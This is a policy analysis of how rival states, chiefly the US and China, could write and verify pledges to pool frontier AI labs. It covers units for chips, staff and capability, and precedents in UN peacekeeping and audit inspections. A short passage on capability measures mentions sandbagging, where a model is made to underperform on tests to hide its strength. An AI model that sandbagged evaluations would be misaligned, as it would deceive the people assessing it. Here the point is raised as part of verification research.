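# Verifying state pledges to contribute AI labs to a joint international project

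## What a state promises when it pledges an AI lab

A frontier lab is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the best current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual Western examples, DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese one, and France's Mistral qualifies under a loose definition. Governments mostly treat these labs as national assets and use them to compete with other states. A few researchers have proposed that rival states instead put their leading labs into one joint international project, so that every member gets the most capable systems at the same time and none has to fear another pulling ahead.

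A state would join such a project by pledging to contribute specified labs, or parts of them. Its partners would then have to check whether it kept the pledge. In verification terms, the state that must show it has complied is the Prover, and the partner or body that checks is the Verifier. When states pool their labs, each is both. Checking matters most under equal-terms pooling, where the partners make contributions that they count as equal and receive equal rights in the project. This is because a state that secretly contributes less than it pledged still receives the same rights as the others.

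The United States and China have the labs that would matter most, but their pledges raise different problems. China is a party-state, in which a ruling party directs the government and can also direct firms. Beijing can order a lab to join, but outsiders have trouble seeing what stayed outside the project. Reporters, courts and former employees make much of American labs' business public, but these labs are private companies, and Washington may not be able to make them join.

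### The parts of a lab

The name of a company covers several kinds of asset, and a handover means something different for each.

| Part | Can a state move it? | Can the giver keep a copy? | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (the specialised chips, and the data centres holding them) | Chips, yes; a data centre and its power supply stay where they are, and the owner can only assign their use | No | Yes, if it stands on the giver's soil |
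| Staff | Yes, if they agree to go or the state can make them | No, though colleagues at home may know the same things | Yes, by recall or resignation; what they taught remains |
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Yes, over a network or on a drive | Yes, an exact one | No, once the partner holds a readable copy |
| Training methods and data | Code and datasets, yes; unwritten know-how travels only with people | Yes | No |
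| Legal title (shares, patents, contracts) | Yes, by signature | No | Yes, by a new law, decree or court ruling |

Compute is the easiest part of a lab to monitor. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiable controls are easier to place on chips than on data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects. A chip doing the project's work also cannot do a rival's work at the same time. But labs rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so a state that pledges a lab may be pledging little more than a lease on its compute. Chinese firms also rent computing power in data centres outside China, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing could therefore hand over a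 whole company in good faith and still leave out some of the machines the company depends on.

Weights pose the opposite problem. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and copies cost almost nothing. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state that hands over weights can still use the model, but it gives up its lead over the partner and cannot regain that lead by asking for the file back. The partner receives a finished model, but to build the next one it also needs the training code, the data, the records of failed experiments, and ideally the people who remember why those experiments failed.

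Legal title is simple to check because most of it is recorded in company registers and contracts, but it is weak evidence that the project has received the rest of the lab. A project could own every share in a lab whose best engineers had moved to a new state institute a month earlier.

### Who can order a lab to join

The Chinese party-state has several ways to influence private firms. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any enterprise with three or more party members, and company law obliges firms to provide the conditions for its work. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private technology firm, the committee's influence is less formal and varies a good deal. The state can also acquire a special management share, a stake of around one per cent that carries a board seat and a say in certain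 decisions. A state-backed investor took such a stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021.

China's security laws reinforce these arrangements. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts giving data to foreign authorities, and a 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage to cover more kinds of documents and data. Beijing can use these powers to bring a lab into a joint project, but also to keep the lab's employees from telling a Verifier about whatever Beijing left out.

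Chinese regulators have a further advantage because China's rules on generative AI services let them inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that serve the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Since the rules apply only to public services, they would seem not to cover a model that a lab built and used only in-house, though a party-state has other ways of finding out about it.

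The US government can stop a private lab from doing many things, but it has much less power to make one join a project. Export law lets it forbid the sale of chips and the transfer of technical know-how to foreigners. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue. The Biden administration also used the act in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Neither law lets the government hand a company to an international body. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority from Congress to do so. Even if Congress authorized a seizure, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners, and the staff could still resign. An American pledge to contribute a lab would therefore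 be a promise to persuade the lab, pay it or pass legislation.

The US government also has weaker legal rights to inspect American labs. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has called for independent evaluators inside each lab with continuing access to training, but Zhao stresses in The Indian Express that no current US regulation provides for this. A government that pledges a lab can accurately declare only what it knows, so an American inventory of the lab's models and chips would depend largely on what the company chose to tell officials.

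Europe has private AI labs, such as Mistral, and public supercomputers. Governments would have to bargain for the labs. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American group Alphabet, so a British pledge of DeepMind would need the consent of a parent company subject to American law. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the European Union and participating states fund together, buys supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany and allots time on them to researchers and companies. European governments could promise time on these machines more or less directly, subject to the rules they share.

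### Two designs for a joint project

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue for an outright merger in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They begin with the dangers of a race, in which the state that comes second could face a rival with unassailable military power, and a state that sees itself falling behind has a motive to attack before the leader finishes. They do not favor disarmament on the nuclear model, because a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines and growth it expects from it.

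Goldstein and Salib's alternative relies on software being cheap to share. If the leader sends the laggard a copy of its model, the two are level again and neither can dominate the other. They also note that a state might secretly build a better model and share an inferior one, a problem that recurs throughout this subject.

They propose merging the labs themselves. They imagine OpenAI and DeepSeek combined as "OpenSeek", which would offer the highest pay in the field and soon have the world's largest stock of compute, since both governments would put their AI investment into it. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two states would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. Equal access to the weights would be of little use to a country with so much less inference compute that it could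 run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of the model.

A secret model could undermine Goldstein and Salib's assurance, which holds only as long as the joint lab remains the best in the world. A partner has no direct way of observing whether it does, because it can't see the models of a programme it doesn't suspect exists. Easy copying adds to the temptation to cheat, since a state with a hidden team would receive everything OpenSeek produced and would need to add only a modest improvement of its own. A joint lab that had drawn in the best researchers and most of the chips would make cheating harder by leaving any hidden team short of both, but how much harder depends on how much each state contributed and how much it kept. The merger therefore makes it more important that contributions are complete, but provides no way to check that they are.

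*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out a more detailed and much less equal plan. Its author calls it work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries essential to chip-making: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries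 in good standing would share 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23.

China could join, but only as a non-founder, on the assumption that the United States would not accept it as a founder. The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold by itself. The largest decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

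Forethought proposes that this project hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than receive labs as contributions. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. If the American government could not lawfully hand over a lab, it could still sign a contract with one, and in that respect the plan suits American conditions better than a merger does.

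Forethought's proposal also addresses the risk that the strongest partner takes the result for itself. Half of the data centres would be on US soil, so the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches that could shut them down. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute the parts among the founders, who could unlock them only with the consent of two-thirds. Because these measures protect only what is already inside the project, members would also agree to ban all other frontier training runs. Someone would have to police that ban in every member state, which is harder than anything done inside the project.

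### What the Oxford finding covers

A study by Harack and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, sorts possible AI agreements into five families. In two of them, one state transfers knowledge or resources to another. In the other three, states pool resources toward a common goal, prepare for emergencies, or regulate AI development and deployment under shared rules. The study finds that transfers are verifiable within political limits, because the sender must be able to tolerate the risk that the receiver misuses what it receives. It rates pooling as the most verifiable of the five, describing it as "quite verifiable even today".

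The paper argues that states regularly set up institutions to solve shared problems, and that these are designed in ways that tend to give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. It cites the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries put industries central to war-making under a common authority in the 1950s. The argument is sound for what happens to a contribution after it arrives, because a member with staff inside the project and a seat on its board can see how the project uses the chips. But it does not settle whether the contributor held something back, since a seat on OpenSeek's board would not reveal a data centre that Beijing or Washington never mentioned.

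Two of the study's assumptions widen that gap. To keep their conclusions robust, Harack and colleagues suppose that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may sharply raise what a given amount of compute can do. If these assumptions hold, a state might be able to run a rival effort from several small hidden facilities instead of one enormous one.

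Forethought's ban on outside training also belongs to the "regulate" family, because it prohibits certain computations. The study rates rules on data-centre computations as not verifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The ban therefore adds a heavy requirement to a treaty that pools labs, because partners can already check the pooling but cannot yet check that members are not competing with the pool.

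A Verifier therefore needs to check more than whether the project looks after its property. Suppose China pledges DeepSeek and the United States pledges OpenAI. The United States will want to know whether the weights China delivers are really those of DeepSeek's best model, and whether the engineers China sends are the ones who built that model. These are questions of authenticity, meaning whether the contribution is what the declaration says it is.

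Completeness means that the state has withheld nothing the pledge covers. A state could hand over an authentic model while a better one stays in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, or in San Francisco. Completeness is much harder to prove than authenticity, because an inspector can test a model she has been given, but no single test can rule out the existence of another.

A state can contribute an entire lab and still use its people, chips and models for a rival national effort. Exclusivity rules this out, and a state would break it by diverting chip time to that effort or by having staff report what they learn to a team at home. For model weights, the partners have to decide what, if anything, exclusivity means, since Goldstein and Salib want each country to have its own version of the model and run it freely.

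The state also promises delivery, which means that the contribution arrives on time and continues for as long as promised. It has to continue because a lab that stops recruiting and buying equipment will be out of date within a year or two. On paper, delivery looks like the American side's weakest point, because a pledge may need money from Congress, the consent of shareholders and researchers who are willing to stay. China's weak point is completeness. Both problems can arise on either side, however, since American companies can also hide a model and a Chinese leadership can change its mind.

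### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed to far less than a joint lab. From 20 to 23 September 2026, American and Chinese trade teams met in New York and Washington and set up a dialogue on AI under the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites a statement by China's commerce ministry that the two sides held the first session during those talks. After Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the White House confirmed the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House did not say which incidents would call for using the channel. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

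The plans for the next round stayed within the same topics. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed a common scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and the inclusion of more countries in the discussion. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments set the session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

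Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the state news agency report carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments are therefore a long way from exchanging inventories of their laboratories.

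No government appears to have publicly offered to pool its frontier labs with a rival's, and official accounts of the autumn's talks do not mention the idea. The closest pledge is European and involves only allies. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, does. Trump does not want to share the American lead, and the experts who spoke to VOA before the November round did not expect the United States and China to discuss technological cooperation at all. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Commerce Department's November rules cut Chinese firms off from rented chips abroad,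 restricting a resource that a joint lab would have to share.

There is still some room for negotiation. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said at the start of December that Washington was not seeking the "strangulation" of China and that its strategy left it open to a deal of some kind. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported his remarks days before a fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year. Colby was speaking about relations in general and made no offer on AI.

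In September, David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, made the most direct official objection to any ambitious agreement, arguing that nobody could check whether China was honouring a commitment on AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His objection doesn't hold for every agreement, since Harack and colleagues identify several kinds that states could verify with existing means. It is stronger against a promise not to train frontier models outside a joint project, which they estimate would take years of preparation to check.

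## Writing a pledge that can be checked

If a government promises to "contribute our leading lab", a partner would struggle to show later that it had withheld anything it promised. "Leading" could refer to the best model, the most users or the most chips. "Lab" could mean a company, its research division or little more than the brand. "Contribute" doesn't specify how much of the lab, from when or for how long. If the partner complains that the lab's best engineers never joined the project, the government can answer that it never promised those engineers.

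A checkable pledge consists of claims that two inspectors with the same access would judge the same way. For example, a state could declare that the companies named in an annex held 100,000 chips of stated types at stated addresses on 1 March, and that the project will have the use of all of them for three years from 1 September. An inspector could find that claim to be false. The state submits such claims in a baseline declaration, a dated inventory that its partners later use to check what arrives. Before the state writes it, the partners have to agree on which companies it covers, which date it describes, and which units it uses for compute, staff and capability.

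### Which companies count

The simplest declaration names legal entities by registration number. An inspector can check the list against company registers, accounts and payrolls. But the list can leave out the owners of a lab's compute, even when the lab does not rent from a cloud company. For example, DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which has the same founder and bought the chips for DeepSeek's early models. Google DeepMind trains its models in Google's data centres.

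Once the partners agree on a list of labs, a state can also hold back people or research by moving them to an organization that isn't on it. China could found a new institute and lend it a listed lab's best team, and an American parent company could move a research group into a subsidiary that the list leaves out. The Soviet Union did something similar around the signing of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, when it reassigned three army divisions to its navy and argued that their equipment no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. Western governments delayed ratification until the Soviet Union backed down the following year.

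The pledge could instead define the lab by what it does, covering any organisation under the same control that had trained a model above a stated size in the previous two years. This would catch the new institute, but the inspector would have to find out who trained what, which is far harder than reading a register. "Under the same control" could also be too broad in a party-state. If the Communist Party can direct any firm, the definition might cover Alibaba, Huawei and most of the Chinese technology industry, which Beijing would be very unlikely to accept. The partners probably need a list of names for routine checks and a narrower clause on function to cover organisations that appear later.

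### Choosing the baseline date

A state that knows the baseline date in advance can move assets out of a lab before that date. It can end a lease on chips and let another ministry sign a new one, or have engineers resign and hire them elsewhere. Before it signed the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the Soviet Union similarly moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, outside the area where the treaty counted them.

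The partners can make this harder by choosing a past date, such as twelve months before the talks became public, when nobody had a reason to prepare. Inspectors would then have to reconstruct the lab from invoices, payrolls and electricity bills, some of which may be missing or altered. The inventory would also describe older chips and a weaker model than the lab has now. It therefore makes sense to require inventories for both the past date and the present, and to have the state explain every difference. There will be many differences because chips break and people change jobs, but inspectors can start by investigating those the state can't explain.

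States may not want to show each other these inventories while they are still bargaining. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can commit itself to an account of what it has done well before its partner checks that account. They expect the state being checked to prefer a long gap, to protect its secrets, and its partner to prefer a short one, because a breach could continue in the meantime. A state can make this commitment by publishing a cryptographic hash of its inventory, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. When the state later reveals the inventory, its partner recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. A match proves that nobody has edited the inventory since the state committed to it, but not that the inventory was true in the first place.

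### Units for compute

**Chip counts.** Chips have serial numbers, and inspectors can count them on site. But a pledge of 100,000 chips gives a state an incentive to send its oldest ones. The partners can limit this by counting only certain types. Harack and colleagues set out the options: counting only the newest AI chips, of which a few million existed in mid-2025, including older generations as well, or including even the graphics cards in home computers, which would add a very large number of devices. A narrow scope keeps the count manageable but lets a state run a separate project on chips that aren't counted.

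**Reference chips.** The partners could instead convert every chip into a number of reference chips. This removes the reward for sending old hardware, but the conversion rate depends on what the partners measure. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, to stay within American export limits. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the H20 does arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the speed of the H100, a standard data-centre chip, but reads its memory about a fifth faster. Arithmetic speed matters most for training a model, and memory speed often matters more for running one. If the H100 were the reference chip, an H20 could therefore count as 0.15 or 1.2 reference chips, and each state would argue for the measure that favoured its own hardware.

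Ratings for single chips also leave out how well the chips work together. Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by wiring hundreds of them into one system. The partners could time a standard training job on each cluster and use the results to set the exchange rate. That would be fairer, though a state could tune its cluster for the test.

**Guaranteed chip-hours.** The state promises the project a certain number of hours on chips of a given type. The project can check this from its own logs, since its engineers will notice when the machines are unavailable. A state could still meet its quota with interrupted hours, or with chips scattered across sites that have slow connections, so the pledge would need a minimum cluster size and a limit on interruptions. Chip-hours are a good measure of what a state delivers but a poor measure of whether it has contributed all its chips, because a log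 of the hours supplied doesn't record the chips the state kept.

### Units for staff and capability

Headcount is easy to check against payroll and tax records, but a state can easily inflate it with new graduates. A list of named people is better evidence because a partner can look up their publications and interview them. But the state chooses the names, and a partner may not notice if it leaves out an engineer who has spent three years on secret work and published nothing. Naming people also shows foreign recruiters and intelligence services whom to approach, and in a democracy anyone on the list can resign the next day. A pledge to fill specific roles allows for turnover. For example, a state that promises to keep a head of pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) has to replace anyone who leaves the post, though the replacement could be less capable.

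A sensible pledge would name a small core of people, define roles for the rest and use headcount only as a rough check. It should also rely less on staff than on compute. Harack and colleagues argue that oversight of personnel does not scale as oversight of hardware does, and that a partner may realistically have to be much less certain about personnel.

Test scores are the easiest measure of capability to use, since both partners can put the same questions to their models. But a state can make its contribution look stronger by training the model on those questions or close copies of them. It can also hide how good another model is by making it underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. And a lab can meet a pledge to deliver "a model scoring at least 80" while keeping a model that scores 95 for itself.

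Handing over weights lets the partner test the model directly. The state's best way to cheat is then to supply a slightly older or smaller version. This is harder if the state also hands over training records, such as the code, the list of data, and the logs of how the model improved during training. The partner can use them to compare the compute the model should have needed with the compute the state declared. A company would resist handing over these records most, because they are among a lab's most valuable secrets. With or without the records, the pledge has to cover successor models, because a frontier model is overtaken within months.

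### The UN's register of pledged troops

The United Nations has long dealt with similar pledges, in which governments offer soldiers, police and helicopters for missions that may not exist yet. In the 1990s it kept a roster of forces that governments had placed on stand-by. In an account of the mission in Rwanda, Laegreid calls the roster an improvement because it gave officials a clearer view of what might be available, but notes that it did not guarantee that states would commit any troops. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then secretary-general, later reported that when the Security Council enlarged the mission in May 1994, during the genocide, none of the 19 governments with troops on stand-by agreed to send them.

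The present register, the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System, dates from a summit in 2015. The United Nations' *What we do* describes its four levels. A pledged unit moves up a level as UN staff learn more about it. The table shows these levels alongside totals from the UN Department of Peacekeeping Operations' *Current and Emerging Uniformed Capability Requirements for United Nations Peacekeeping* (2016), the United Nations' *Uniformed Capability Requirements for UN Peacekeeping* (2021) and the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Current and Emerging Uniformed Capability Requirements for United Nations Peacekeeping* (2024).

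| Level | What it requires | Ready within | Units, Dec 2016 | Units, March 2021 | Units, Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The state registers the unit with all the required details | No estimate | 131 | 134 | 155 |
| 2 | A UN team visits and finds that the unit meets the standard | 180 days | 42 | 55 | 65 |
| 3 | Lists of equipment and personnel match the UN's specification for that type of unit | 120 days | Not given | 21 | 14 |
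| Rapid deployment | A UN team visits again to verify that people and equipment are available at once | 60 days | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Deployed or deploying | | | 23 | 55 | None listed for 2024/25 |

The system has made pledges more useful. According to the United Nations, every deployment since 2019 has come from the register, and 13 units have deployed from the rapid level. In 2016 the missions in Mali and South Sudan still lacked helicopters, special forces and infantry. The United Nations' *Uniformed Capability Requirements Paper June 2026* (2026) reports that no mission has gaps and that two more units are preparing to go to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

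In December 2024, however, more than six in ten of the 248 registered units were still at Level 1, where the UN has little beyond the state's own description. The UN stated in 2021 that even Level 3 does not mean a country has made a final commitment to deploy. States also pledge what they have, which is not always what missions need. The UN noted in its section on police that 89 per cent of pledges in June 2026 came from English-speaking countries, although two of the major missions work in French.

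At a peacekeeping conference in Berlin in May 2025, 74 states made pledges that included 88 military and police units. Chen, in *Reflections on the 2025 Peacekeeping Ministerial*, argued that such conferences reinforce the military's dominance of peacekeeping at the expense of political solutions, and suggested winding them down. He also doubted that most of the pledged units would ever deploy, because peacekeeping has been shrinking for a decade. Bernama's *Global Peacekeeping at Risk as Troop Numbers Hit 25-Year Low* (2026) cites a count of 78,633 personnel in peace operations worldwide at the end of 2025, 49 per cent fewer than in 2016. The low deployment figures are therefore weak evidence of whether states pledged in good faith, because the UN never asked for most of the units. A joint AI project would call on every pledge at once, so its members would learn much sooner whether states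 had pledged in good faith.

Some features of the register would suit the AI project. A state could gain rights in the project step by step, with observer status when it files its declaration, a vote after inspectors have visited, and access to the joint model once its own contribution is working. Assessments should also expire. In July 2024 the UN Department of Peace Operations downgraded units that had not met its revised requirements, and UN assessments lapse after five years. For an AI lab, six months would be more suitable. The cost of visits should not be an obstacle. One United Nations project paid for nine assessment visits, eight verification visits and two workshops on a budget of $395,182. Inspecting a lab would cost far more than inspecting an infantry company, but there are only a handful of labs.

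The precedent helps least with completeness. United Nations guidance describes a Level 2 pledge as capturing what a state could make available in a "precise, complete, and verifiable manner", but this refers to the unit on offer. The UN has no reason to care how many other battalions the country keeps at home, whereas partners in a joint AI project would care a great deal about any labs a state left out of its pledge.

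### A specimen declaration

Suppose a party-state and a democracy each pledge a lab and announce that the contributions are equal because each includes 100,000 chips. The numbers in this example are invented. The democracy's chips are the reference chips, and each of the party-state's chips does arithmetic at 0.4 times their speed and reads memory at 0.8 times their speed. The party-state can order its lab to give the project 95 per cent of each chip's time, while the democracy's lab insists on keeping 40 per cent for its paying customers.

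| Line in the declaration | Party-state | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reference chips, by arithmetic speed | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Reference chips, by memory speed | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Guaranteed chip-hours a year | 832 million | 526 million |
| The same hours on reference chips, by arithmetic speed | 333 million | 526 million |
| Staff on the payroll | 1,200 | 600 |
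| Named senior researchers | 30 | 60 |
| Best declared model's score on a shared test | 80 | 80 |
| Training records | Complete | Summaries only |
| All AI chips in the country | 250,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share of those chips pledged | 40% | 5% |

Both governments could defend the word "equal", and each could claim to be giving more than the other. The party-state supplies 58 per cent more chip-hours, but the democracy supplies 58 per cent more when the hours are converted to reference chips. The party-state sends twice as many staff but half as many senior researchers. The two models have the same score, but only the democracy will learn how its partner's model was made.

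Correcting one line makes another worse. To match the arithmetic speed of the democracy's 100,000 reference chips, the party-state would have to pledge all 250,000 AI chips in the country, while the democracy would still give up only a twentieth of its stock. If the partners instead required equal shares of their stocks, the democracy would have to pledge 800,000 chips, with twenty times the arithmetic speed of the party-state's contribution. No choice of unit removes the problem, because the two countries are unequal.

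A pledge of money is easy to check and hard to disguise, because the contribution is a sum in an account. In Forethought's plan, for example, the founders invest in proportion to their equity. But a state that pledges a working lab still needs someone to price it, and a party-state can set the prices that its own firms charge. ITER, the international fusion project in France, credits its members for components at values they agreed beforehand. A joint AI project could do something similar, but the partners would then be bargaining over prices instead of units.

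The partners would be more honest if they negotiated their rights and treated each line of the declaration as a separate obligation. "Equal" would then mean that they had agreed to treat the two packages as equal, and an inspector would only have to check what the packages contain. For compute, the declaration should give chip counts by type and guaranteed hours, with any exchange rate fixed in advance. For models, it should require weights and training records, with test scores used only as a cross-check.

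The declaration also needs the last two lines of the table, which governments would be most tempted to leave out. It should list everything the pledge could cover and mark each item as contributed or kept, so that any chip or model found outside the list is a breach. If it listed only contributions, inspectors could not tell that something was missing. In the specimen, the party-state would have to list the 150,000 chips it is keeping and the democracy its remaining 1.9 million. Some of these would belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies, so the information that proves a state's compliance could also compromise its security, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Most of the democracy's chips would belong to private companies, so its government would need a law requiring them to report their chips before it could complete the declaration.

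## Getting inspectors into state-directed and private labs

A partner that wants to check a baseline declaration has to send inspectors to count the chips, read the files and question the staff. Public information about American labs, such as the location of a data centre, gives foreign inspectors no right to enter. The owner can refuse them, and the US government would generally need a warrant to overrule the owner. Beijing could order a Chinese lab to admit inspectors at short notice, and could withdraw their access just as quickly.

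In July 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first trip to China since 2019. It had sought meetings with leaders of the AI, robotics and biotechnology industries, according to UDN's *理解兩國關係 美中經濟安全檢討委員會7年來首訪中*. The delegation met officials, think tanks and businesses in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, but World Journal's *暌違7年的中國行結束 USCC：致力每年至少一次訪華* reports that it could not see some of the technology companies it had asked to visit. Beijing regards the commission as unfriendly and had no obligation to give it access, so the trip is weak evidence of how China would treat inspectors under a treaty.

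Beijing's actions the following month are more worrying for a Verifier, because they ended some inspections over a dispute about other things. Beijing stopped using US-based agencies for some of the factory inspections that its product-certification system requires, and it barred Chinese organisations from dealing with seven American bodies, several of which trace supply chains or assess labour risks. The Standard's *China targets US firms and drone exports after FCC, Xinjiang actions* (2026) describes these orders as a response to American measures on telecoms, testing laboratories, drones and Xinjiang.

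### American audit inspectors in China

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept it out for most of the board's history. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2022), Chinese authorities invoked state-secrets laws. The trade magazine The Accountant adds that Chinese law required companies to keep records of their business in China inside the country. The two sides signed a memorandum on sharing documents in 2013, but it changed little. Chinese companies kept raising money in New York even though American regulators could not inspect their auditors.

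In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that it had invented a large part of its sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required American markets to stop trading the shares of companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect, if the board found three years in a row that Chinese authorities were obstructing it. The board made its first such finding in 2021. By 13 December 2022 the list of companies at risk of a trading ban had reached 173, including Alibaba, Baidu and the oil company Sinopec, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*.

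The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB (2022) says it had insisted on choosing which firms and audits to inspect and which suspected violations to investigate, without consulting Chinese officials. It had also insisted that its staff be able to see complete working papers, keep what they needed, and question anyone who had worked on the audits.

The board then tested the agreement before declaring it a success. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They deliberately picked audits of the kinds that Beijing had previously closed to them, including those of large state-owned companies. They also added audits after the inspection began, including one because of a firm's disclosure on the first day of fieldwork. Chinese regulators delivered two large batches of documents on time and produced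 the witnesses the board had named. The PCAOB reported that nobody withheld or blacked out anything it asked for, and it withdrew its finding of obstruction on 15 December.

The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In those seven audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work (PCAOB 2023). The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said such rates were normal for a first inspection anywhere.

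The board was reporting on its own success, but results this bad make it unlikely that the Chinese side staged the whole exercise. They are weaker evidence that Beijing would open something it really wanted to hide. The results embarrassed accounting firms, and the inspectors read the auditors' files without entering the companies. Beijing could also take its most sensitive companies out of reach. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including Sinopec and PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Inspectors could still look at past audits, but a company that has left the exchange eventually drops out of the scheme. A state that pools its labs could likewise leave its most secret one out of the pledge.

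The access has lasted longer than many people expected. With a second round of inspections, the PCAOB planned to reach auditors covering 99 per cent of the relevant market value by the end of 2023. Bloomberg Tax reported that in July 2025 the board barred a Hong Kong firm for life over its audits of Luckin and two other companies. Sources told the Taipei Times (2023) that the audit firms being inspected had used the first reports as a guidebook to prepare for the second round. An AI lab would learn from its first inspection in the same way, so inspectors would need to vary their questions.

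The current American leadership is less sure that the access is real. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the PCAOB's new members would look into it. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) described suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). It was the first mainland visit by a head of the PCAOB, and Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side still called complete access the key to further cooperation.

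Inspections can also weaken because of changes at the inspecting body. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes cuts to the PCAOB's staff and resources, and raises the suspicion that its inspectors are under pressure to go easy on the largest audit firms. A joint AI project would face a similar risk if a member put good relations ahead of rigorous inspections.

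China opened its audit files after more than a decade of talks because its companies otherwise faced a ban from trading on American exchanges. Congress kept that threat in place after the agreement and cut the period before a ban from three years to two. A lab like DeepSeek has no American share listing to lose, so a pooling agreement would need its own penalty, most obviously the loss of access to the joint models.

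### Managed access at chemical plants

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have to enter privately owned plants because many chemicals used in weapons are also used in inks, pesticides and medicines. These plants have trade secrets to protect and are usually not violating the convention. Before the pandemic, the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, visited about 240 industrial sites a year.

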